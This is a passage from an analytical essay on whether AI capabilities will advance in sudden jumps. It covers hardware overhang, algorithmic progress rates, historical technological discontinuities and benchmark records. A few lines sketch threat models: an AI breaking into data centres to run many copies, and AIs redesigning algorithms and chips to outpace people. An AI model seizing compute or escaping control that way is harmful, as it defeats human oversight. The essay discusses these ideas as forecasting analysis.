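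Christiano's argument now fits better where companies have invested less. The commenters' examples were operating a computer through its screen and running a small shop. Anthropic had a Claude model try running a shop, blamed many of the model's mistakes on missing tools and poor instructions, and thought better scaffolding could fix them. If that is right, a modest effort would bring a large gain, as Christiano had expected of agents in general.

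### Does early success attract more money?

A successful product can bring investors, engineers and competitors into the whole field. This might speed up later progress as well as current progress, making the claw-back negative. Christiano knew of this objection and granted that the question wasn't straightforward, but he thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI strongly supported the opposite conclusion.

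Christiano and Habryka had already argued about a real case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), earlier in 2023. Christiano had helped develop RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, while he worked at OpenAI. Critics said that it made AI more useful and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer and invested less, then rushed to catch up when they saw their mistake. He preferred a world in which training a transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because spending has less room to grow suddenly from the higher level. He thought such effects would cancel most of the delay gained by avoiding RLHF.

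Habryka thought RLHF had been crucial to the success of ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, largely because it started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that RLHF mattered less than OpenAI's decisions to train the model to talk directly with ordinary users and to release it in a way that made it much easier to try. He added that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would probably have found out by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

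The gap between Habryka and Christiano narrowed when they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI and might make the race worse. He also worried that more companies at the frontier would make regulation harder, an effect that a formula counting only days leaves out.

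Whether extra early spending slows progress later depends partly on what the money buys. Suppose spending would have been 1, 2, 4, 8, 8 and 8 units over six years, where 8 is the most companies can afford. An early success moves the increase forward by a year, so spending becomes 2, 4, 8, 8, 8 and 8.

If capability depends only on the largest training run a company can afford each year, the early start gives a one-year lead at first and no lead from the fourth year on. The whole gain is lost, so the claw-back is 1. If capability depends instead on the total amount of research done, the early start puts the field half a year ahead after one year. After six years, the field has done 38 units of work instead of 31, which puts it seven eighths of a year ahead. Each day gained at the start has grown to 1.75 days, so the claw-back is −0.75.

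Real progress depends on both. Knowledge also carries over from one model to the next. One of Christiano's readers objected that people who spend years building agents for weak models will know how to build them when stronger models arrive. Christiano's argument is therefore most convincing when investors are already near their spending limit, and least convincing when success leads them to raise it.

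One of his examples assumes a limit of this kind. He thought the world would be safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and more, but worse, computers. He expected that further progress would then have been expensive, slow and easier to regulate. He was less sure about speeding up AI in 2023 and thought it would do harm on average, because society was by then investing more in understanding AI and spending was already set to grow quickly.

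The objection about money is stronger for a popular product than for a technical improvement that few people hear about. Early agents drew public attention before they worked well, so they probably attracted some investment earlier than it would otherwise have come. Christiano's guesses made the trade exactly break even, so a small increase in investment would turn it into a loss. For example, if new investment reduced the claw-back from 0.5 to 0.3, a later day would have to be worth at least 3.3 days now, instead of 2, to justify advancing agents early.

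## How can unused computing power turn one advance into a jump?

A new chip takes years to reach the market in large numbers, but a company can install a new program on every computer it owns within days. If those computers are already far more powerful than the program needs, one software advance can produce many capable AI systems almost at once.

### Late software

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, responded to researchers such as Moravec, who expected cheap computers as powerful as a brain to lead to human-level AI within a few decades. In his summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg accepted that computers would keep getting faster but doubted that good software would follow automatically. Computing capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, without a comparable improvement in AI. He thought the necessary ideas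 might take time, because researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. For the same reason, ten thousand people probably can't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten.

As with brain emulation, the effect of human-level AI's arrival depends on whether computing power or software comes last. If computing power comes last, the first such AI will need about the largest machine its developers can afford. Suppose instead that the software arrives 20 years after the first machine that could have run it, and that the computing power available at a given price doubles every two years. A machine of the same price can then run 2^10, or about 1,000, copies of the AI on the first day.

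Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and very sudden one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. Salamon (2011) added that spare hardware could make a single AI think much faster than a person.

This is an argument for even progress, since the danger comes from software lagging far behind hardware. Sandberg suggested working harder on the software, though he presumed this was difficult, or somebody would have done it already. He also mentioned slowing improvements in chips, but asked who would want to.

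Like Byrnes's forecast, the argument is strongest if AI software is nearly useless until the last insight arrives.

### Better algorithms and more copies

A better algorithm has the same effect as extra computers, but Eth and Davidson point out that nobody has to manufacture chips first, so this kind of progress could be especially rapid.

The machines that trained a model can also run many copies of it afterwards. If training takes C operations over T seconds, and one copy needs f operations a second, then:

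number of copies = C ÷ (T × f)

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations over 100 days, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. If one copy of the model writes 100 words or pieces of words a second and uses 100 billion parameters for each, it needs about 2 × 10^13 operations a second. The same machines can then run about 580,000 copies.

The number is so large because a model processes so much text in training. By the usual approximations, this one would process about 170 trillion words and pieces of words, and a single copy would need about 53,000 years to write that much.

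In practice the machines would run fewer copies, because chips often wait for data from memory when they run a model. But even a quarter as many copies, running day and night, would work as many hours a week as 600,000 full-time employees.

Copies would help more with work that divides easily, such as searching many programs for security flaws, than with work that has to happen in sequence. Sandberg's point about ten thousand researchers applies to copies too, since half a million of them would still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

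### What the copies replace

AI Impacts thinks the ability to copy software may amplify a jump that has some other cause, but finds it hard to see how copying could start one. All software is easy to copy, yet new programs rarely cause sudden change, because many copies of something slightly worse are usually running already. A better audio player, for example, replaces a slightly inferior one on each machine, and people switch gradually because the player they have is nearly as good.

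On this view, the size of the jump from running the 580,000 copies depends on how much more useful work the new model does than the last one. If the company was already running 580,000 copies of a model that did 95 percent as much useful work, the new model adds about 5 percent.

The reply fails when the new system is much better than whatever the machines were running before. AI Impacts gives the example of human-level AI developed in 2018, which would have been so much more useful than existing software that it might have quickly spread to a great deal of hardware. A missing piece could have the same effect by turning a model that can't do a job into one that can. The number of AI systems able to do the job would then go from zero to 580,000.

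People may also switch to a new model faster than they did with audio players, because a company that runs its model in its own data centres can replace it for every customer on the same day. Gradual adoption therefore gives less protection than it used to, and most of the protection has to come from the new model being only slightly better than the last.

### Chess programs on old computers

In chess, researchers can directly measure what old hardware could have done with better software. For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, and slower versions of itself and older programs. Hippke restricted how many positions the program could examine, then worked out which older computers could have examined that many.

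In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips. The chess program Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions a second. The Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, ran about 70 million. With Stockfish 8, a desktop computer could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him. Hippke estimated that this overhang of unused computing power was at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude.

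The overhang was smaller on even older machines, since no program can do much with very little computing. Neural-network programs also did worse on old hardware. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, and some older machines might not have had enough memory to run such a program. A new kind of AI may need hardware that is still scarce, so old chips are not always part of an overhang.

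Hippke later tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). In the first attempt, a 1990s program called Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so the gap could not be measured. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish released about eight years apart. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one, while good home computers had become only about eight times as fast in that time. Hippke attributed 50 to 70 percent of the improvement to better algorithms, although the test covered only quick games.

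These experiments show how much potential old computers had, but chess programs didn't improve in a sudden jump of that size. Programmers found the improvements over many years and released them along the way. They probably couldn't have found them all in 1994, because testing whether a small change helps takes a great many games, and therefore fast computers.

### Altman's argument for starting early

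In 2023, Altman argued for developing AGI soon, before more spare computing power builds up. His argument resembles Sandberg's. If the smartest AI needs a large share of the world's computers to run, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of copies that think thousands of times faster than people. AI then becomes more powerful gradually, giving people time to adapt.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI occupying much of the world's hardware might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and that soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs smarter than people and thinking thousands of times faster. They see plenty of room for such improvements, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small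 city while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They also point out that when training an AI takes more computing power than running it, finishing the training frees machines to run copies, so using every chip doesn't prevent an overhang.

The light bulb comparison misleads in one respect, because a data centre can run many copies of an AI at once. The machines in the illustration above would be equivalent to about 29,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, running at 40 percent of their top speed. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, or about 70 watts for each of the 580,000 copies, which is less than a human body uses. But the training run would take over 5,000 times as much energy as a body uses in 20 years. On these rough figures, AI has much more room to improve its energy efficiency in learning than in running.

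Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that gradual change would be enough. They say nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its developers want, and that encountering smarter AIs as early as possible doesn't solve this. Altman could be right about jumps, but his argument could still be a bad reason to hurry if the problem takes years of work that has to happen in sequence.

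Finally, they accuse Altman of using the argument for starting early as an excuse, since he went on to build far more computing hardware. That argument depends on how many chips exist when the breakthrough comes, whether or not they are idle, so Altman couldn't defend himself by saying that OpenAI uses its chips as they arrive.

Suppose AGI becomes possible when the number of chips times the efficiency of the algorithms reaches 100, and the best possible algorithms have an efficiency of 1,000. With 10 units of chips, AGI arrives when efficiency reaches 10, and algorithms can then improve another 100-fold. With 50 units of chips, AGI arrives sooner, when efficiency is only 2, and algorithms can then improve another 500-fold. Building chips faster therefore brings AGI forward but leaves more room for a later jump. The charge of contradiction is fair, at least against the claim that an early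 start is safer because there are fewer chips.

### From spare chips to a shortage

Conditions favored a hardware overhang before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Steve Newman writes in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games. The same kind of chip could train language models, and chip factories could easily switch to new designs. Newman estimates that the world's supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, or about fivefold a year.

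By the time he wrote, in May 2026, computing power had become scarce. Anthropic's services failed often, and its attempts to free up computing power had accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times. The same month, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for AI models' output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Companies can still move busy chips to different work. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with 27 percent going to serving paying customers and the rest to training, research, free users and other uses. If the company moved all its computing to paid work, it could do up to about 3.7 times as much of that work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing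 in 2025. Taking over all of it would multiply their computing by another factor of 3.3 to 5.

If Anthropic's 27 percent is typical of all three companies, these figures suggest that at most roughly 12 to 19 times as many copies could run. Reaching that limit would mean stopping all training and displacing every other user, so a company acting normally would get a much smaller increase. The limit matters more in an emergency, such as a government seizing data centres or an AI breaking into them.

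### How much computing does a leading model need?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. He was responding, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), to OpenAI's published measurements of its own training. Some of these Claude models set new records, which Kaplan credited to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another reader there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

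If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50, the illustration's run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, or 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in half a year. With that half-year's spending, Anthropic could have paid for about 50 such runs, or perhaps one run 50 times as large if it had known how to use it well.

Altman argued that the smartest AI would be scarce because it would need a sizable share of the world's computers. In 2026 a company could train a record-setting model with a small share of its own computers, which undermines the protection that scarcity was supposed to provide.

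### How fast do algorithms improve?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training computing) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computing, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family used the same methods but different amounts of computing. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms and data therefore had the same effect as multiplying computing by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 5.9.

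The estimate depends heavily on k. Data from each of the three Llama families imply yearly improvements of about 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range is 1 to 50 times. The central estimate rises to 9 times for models with the best algorithms of their time, whatever their capability. The method also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

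MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match a capability some model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It contrasts this with an earlier, lower estimate of about three, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the initial stage of training. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because the first model to reach a level may have used more computing than it needed. For hardware overhang, the catch-up rate shows how quickly existing machines become able to reproduce a known capability, while the frontier rate is a better guide to new capabilities.

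### Do busy chips remove the overhang?

Using every chip fully removes only a limited part of the overhang, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a company whose chips are all busy today can get six times as much training out of them in a year, and 36 times as much in two. If the computation needed to run a model falls at the same rate, algorithms alone will match the 12- to 19-fold gain from reassigning the world's chips in about a year and a half.

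Fast improvement doesn't have to come as a jump, though. At sixfold a year, efficiency rises by about 16 percent a month. A company that adopted each improvement promptly would build up no large backlog, but some improvements have to wait for the next big training run. Someone who sees only one new model a year may therefore see a year of progress arrive at once, as customers of most industries do.

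A single advance can cause a sudden jump only if it is far larger than the usual improvement, so it has to be larger when ordinary progress is faster. The table shows how many years of ordinary algorithmic progress a single advance would equal.

| Usual improvement in algorithms | 10-fold advance | 100-fold advance | 1,000-fold advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 times a year (Stockfish, over about eight years) | 5.3 years | 10.6 years | 15.9 years |
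| 3 times a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times a year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50 times a year | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

A 100-fold advance would have been a substantial jump in chess by AI Impacts' standard of ten years' progress at once. For language models improving sixfold a year, it would equal only about 2.6 years of progress. A ten-year jump would require one advance worth about 60 million times as much computing. That is only mildly reassuring, because 2.6 years of recent AI progress would still be a lot to absorb in a week.

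Reasoning models, a recent example, came from a new training method and could run on existing chips. Ho and colleagues found that extending the earlier trend in September 2024, just before these models appeared, would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. So a major new method on existing hardware sped up progress without causing a large jump.

The next improvements may come faster. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). McCandlish, of Anthropic, also expects that progress may speed up as AI does more algorithm research, even without much larger training runs, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家). If several large improvements came within a few months, their combined effect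 would be much greater than in 2022, because the world would have 1,000 times as much AI computing power.

A shortage of chips could slow such a burst. Some algorithms, like the transformer, help most in large training runs, so part of the measured progress in algorithms came from having more computing power to run them on. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. He guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

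Scarcity also gives companies a strong reason to look for savings, because even a 5 percent improvement in efficiency is worth a lot of money when customers are waiting for computing power. Christiano's argument about heavy investment therefore applies, and ordinary improvements to language models are less likely to cause a jump.

The argument is much weaker for a new approach that few people are working on. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could train on roughly one gaming chip, the relevant hardware includes the graphics chips already in people's homes, which would still be available during a shortage in data centres.

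## How often have other technologies jumped?

If large jumps are rare in technology, anyone who expects one in AI needs a particular reason. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looks for jumps in the history of ships, bridges, weapons, medicines and much else. It lists ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 others that caused smaller or less certain jumps.

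The researchers began with about ninety suggestions, some of which they gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering a bounty for good examples. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a measure that the invention might have changed and for historical data on that measure. They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

They assumed that earlier progress followed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly showed something else, and they reconsidered at every new data point. One surprising point raised the rate they expected, because they included it in the average of past progress, but they generally started a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. Katja Grace of AI Impacts then judged whether each jump clearly broke with the past. In her summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace expects the data to contain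 many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten large events. The causes in the last column of the table below are mostly informed guesses.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once | Probable source of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 | somebody had the means and the wish to build it |
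| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 | one engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 | new principle that could at last span the ocean |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 | much better cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 | unusual demand for range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 | aircraft reached the necessary range |
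| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 | new design theory and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight | about 7,000 | new physics |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 | rockets reached the necessary range |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 | new class of material |

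### Crossing the Atlantic

Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. The fastest ships gained about 0.21 knots a year between 1841 and 1856. The first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 140-character message at an average of about 455 knots, about 441 knots faster than the best ship. In *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate.

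The first cable took 16 hours to transmit Queen Victoria's 98-word message, and Grace calculates that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), after 400 messages an engineer ruined the insulation by raising the voltage to strengthen the signal. The second cable was nearly 80 times as fast as the first, yet it counts as a smaller jump because the first cable had already raised the expected rate of progress.

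The jump came from a new principle, but telegraphs had been working on land for years. Their progress didn't affect this measure until somebody laid a cable across the ocean. Grace attributes most of the eight-year wait for the second cable to a lack of support, so more money would probably have brought it sooner. The money would hardly have made the jump smaller, because an incomplete cable can't carry messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts also looked at a broader measure, the amount of information all kinds of telecommunications could carry multiplied by distance, and found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015.

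Aircraft better support the idea that even progress reduces jumps. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Grace notes that if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aircraft didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The jump grew while range lagged behind speed. Earlier progress on range would have made the jump smaller, though it may not have been possible with modest effort.

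Starting earlier would not have helped in the same way with missiles. An unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so engineers could not have built a slow version first. Grace thinks an observer could still have predicted the jump by tracking the speed of rockets, which was rising faster than that of aircraft.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960, 5 million times, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015).

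Gunpowder in about the year 800 was about half as powerful as TNT, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 was 1.85 times as powerful as TNT, so power grew by roughly 0.11 percent a year. At that rate, the 2,400-fold increase that came with the first nuclear weapons would have taken about 6,800 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to 7,000 years and still finds a jump equal to over 3,000 years of earlier progress with other reasonable choices of trend.

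Nuclear weapons were a jump mainly because they used new physics. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per weight as chemical ones. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so Grace argues in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) that a weak first weapon was hardly possible. One reader disagreed, pointing out that impure plutonium can produce a much weaker explosion. But the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had very little suitable material and wanted a usable weapon quickly, so it had little reason to make a weak one first.

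Spending also jumped. Over a few years, the United States spent roughly 1 percent of one year's national income on the project. Grace guesses that the spending brought the bomb sooner but did not cause the increase in power, since any working bomb would have been a huge advance.

Progress on more paths would have done little to prevent the jump to nuclear weapons. If chemists had doubled the power of ordinary explosives, the atomic bomb would still have been about 1,200 times as powerful as those explosives. Researchers also hadn't neglected nuclear weapons for long, because most physicists did not think them plausible until about 1939.

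The atomic bomb did not clearly bring a sudden drop in the cost of explosive power. Excluding development, an early one cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

### Penicillin and syphilis

AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, despite the introduction of penicillin. The largest departure from the trend was a drop in deaths in about 1940, equal to five years of progress. Penicillin can't have caused it, because even in June 1942 there was only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people.

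Before penicillin, a course of arsenic and bismuth cured over 90 percent of the syphilis patients who completed it, but it took about a year and had serious side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough treatment. Penicillin cut the treatment to about eight days. The government had also begun a national campaign against syphilis in 1938, which may have helped reduce deaths.

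Broad progress probably prevented a jump in syphilis treatment. Before the arsenic drugs arrived in 1910, the usual treatment was mercury, which killed many patients and was not obviously helpful. If doctors had still been using mercury in the 1940s, penicillin would probably have been a much bigger jump.

### Does breadth make trends smoother?

AI Impacts found that trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 1.0 for trends in technical features, such as the energy of particle accelerators. If averaging over many parts makes progress smooth, complicated products should jump less often than simple physical measures, not more.

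The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea to build one that large. Its owners never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. This jump is only weak evidence against averaging, because one person can decide to make a ship enormous, and averaging over the ship's many parts doesn't smooth out that decision.

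Steady progress on one route doesn't prevent a jump on its rival either. In Sood and Tellis's account of electric lighting, arc-discharge lamps improved every few years and overtook gas-discharge lamps, which didn't improve for almost 20 years. A large improvement then put gas discharge ahead again. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) propose a model called Step And Wait as an alternative to rules that assume steady progress, such as Moore's law.

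### Why the figures don't transfer easily to AI

Twelve of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one large and robust jump. AI Impacts chose the 38 trends because they seemed likely to contain such a jump, so it treats 32 percent as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

The answer also depends on the measure and on the expected curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate. Measured against that accelerating trend, the jump was 11 or 13 years. It is similarly unclear which curve to expect for trends in AI.

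Jumps may also be more common on measures that few people are trying to improve. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air. The previous record was about one mile according to Grace, though AI Impacts' data put it nearer ten. The gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload, and was meant to frighten Parisians. Engineers may have been able to build such a gun for some time without having a reason to. Across the whole investigation, features of products averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7.

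In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), Grace suggests as an explanation that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and that there are many small ones to find. This supports Christiano's claim that heavy investment makes progress smoother, although Grace still listed the effect of effort as an open question in 2020. The explanation is less reassuring about safety. Armies cared about cost as well as weight, but the bomb's light weight let one aircraft do the work of a fleet. An AI ability that brings in little revenue could likewise jump and matter a great deal.

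### Sempere's estimate

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that was not compiled to find jumps. For *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he read briefly about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia page on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered the jump big for 12 of the 50, or 24 percent.

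Sempere guessed that closer study would confirm a third of the big jumps as large and robust. That would be 4 technologies out of 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to 10. Among technologies with a big jump, the first came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it began earlier. He took this as roughly a 1 percent chance a year for a technology that jumps at all, and therefore 0.1 percent a year for technologies in general.

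A researcher from AI Impacts pointed out that the group had already studied eight of the 50. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven, somewhat more than the one-third share he had assumed. But the researcher thought the list might exaggerate how often a single technology jumps, because an entry like "robotics" covers many technologies and a jump in any one of them counts for the whole entry. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24 percent of both the broad and the narrow entries. With so few entries, he could easily have missed a real difference.

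A more serious problem is that Sempere counted some technologies because they improved fast. He called radar a discontinuity, though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. Under the definition used here, that could be fast progress without a jump, so 24 percent is probably too high. Sempere thought AI Impacts was too strict, because it did not count the fall in book prices after the printing press as large and robust. AI Impacts had left it out because prices had fallen about as much not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment.

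Another reader, who like Yudkowsky distrusted curves drawn in hindsight, suggested asking whether a change was sudden for the people it affected. For example, large ships improved gradually in Europe but arrived suddenly for the Aztecs. This is a good question about social effects, but it doesn't help estimate how often a technology itself jumps.

### What tends to happen around a major advance

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, finds that the first version of a new technology is almost always bad. The first laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication, and the first transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception Korzekwa knows of. The pattern fits Christiano's view that worse versions come first.

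A poor first version often improves very quickly. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. Surgeons successfully used a laser on an eye within 18 months of its invention. Grace noticed a similar pattern in the data on jumps, where progress changed pace sharply in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump.

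Korzekwa also finds that smaller advances usually come shortly before a famous one, and that experts often disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong, partly because he drew his examples from technologies that people had suggested as examples of jumps.

If AI follows these patterns, people will probably see a weak version of an important new method before a dangerous one, but they may have little time between the two. They may see no weak version at all if a government spends billions on the first attempt. The inventors of the laser could start with a nearly useless device because experiments were cheap, but the builders of the atomic bomb had no material to waste. Large AI training runs are more like the bomb project, although developers can test many ideas on small models first.

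### A base rate for AI

In 2018, AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps extremely low. After the investigation, Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Each trend averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1 percent chance of one in a decade. Sempere's general estimate is the same, but both methods involve a lot of judgment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

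The estimate changes greatly if one counts data points instead of years. About 1.4 percent of new data points in AI Impacts' trends were large, robust jumps. At that rate, a measure with 20 new records in a decade would have a 25 percent chance of at least one such jump. That figure is probably too high for AI, because the improvement from one record to the next tends to be smaller when records are frequent. The yearly rate may be too low, because AI makes far more progress in a year than pyramids or sailing ships did. AI Impacts also estimates that about 14 percent of all progress in its trends came from large, robust jumps.

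Sempere estimated a 30 percent chance that AI will ever have a large, robust jump and, if it does, a 2 percent chance of that jump each year. Together these imply about a 5.5 percent chance of a jump within ten years. He said he had not reached the figures in a principled way and might change them substantially with more thought.

All these estimates concern jumps of at least a century's progress, which is an odd standard for a field that moves as fast as AI. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a century of progress is a factor of about 10^78. One of Sempere's readers imagined a secret American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing about $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computing was then growing, even that 10,000-fold increase would have been a jump of slightly under four years, too small for AI Impacts to count.

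A better base rate would come from data that was not collected to find jumps and that includes smaller ones. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) comes closer, because it measures forecast errors for many technologies. But it treats progress as a steady trend with random variation and does not count jumps.

For now, 0.1 percent a year is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that any one measure jumps by a century's worth of progress, though the true figure for AI could easily be several times higher or lower. There is no comparable base rate for jumps of two or three years' worth of progress, and in AI even a jump that small could be dangerous.

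## Has recent AI progress been smooth, and has it been even?

Smooth progress and even progress are different things. The best models might improve by the same amount every year while one important ability stays far behind the others. Or all abilities might advance together, but in a few large leaps.

Since 2023, researchers have measured AI models often enough to look for jumps worth only a few months of progress.

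### Record scores

On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of models that set a record when they came out. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since then.

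On the day o1-mini was released, the two lines were 4.7 points apart, equal to almost nine months of progress at the earlier rate. So the new method seems to have brought a one-off jump as well as a faster pace. The table shows the results of AI Impacts' formula for some of the largest steps.

| Model | Gain over the previous record | Time since that record | Earlier rate | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
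| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 points | 2.8 months | 6.4 a year | 10 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 6.0 points | 3.2 months | 6.4 a year | 8 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 3.2 points | 1.6 months | 14.2 a year | 1 month |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 5 points | 1.3 to 2.3 months | 14.2 a year | 2 to 3 months |

Progress was very smooth between o1 and the end of June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro made the largest step of the eleven records set in that period. Earlier steps are harder to judge. The best score had been rising by only 3 points a year in the records that existed when o1-mini came out, and at that rate o1-mini's jump equals about two years of progress rather than ten months. That is still far below the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

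The data also begin too late to show whether GPT-4 was a jump. It scored 126, while a version of GPT-3.5 from three months later scored 113. The best score then hardly moved for almost a year, when Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points. Progress over those years was much less steady than a straight line through the scores suggests.

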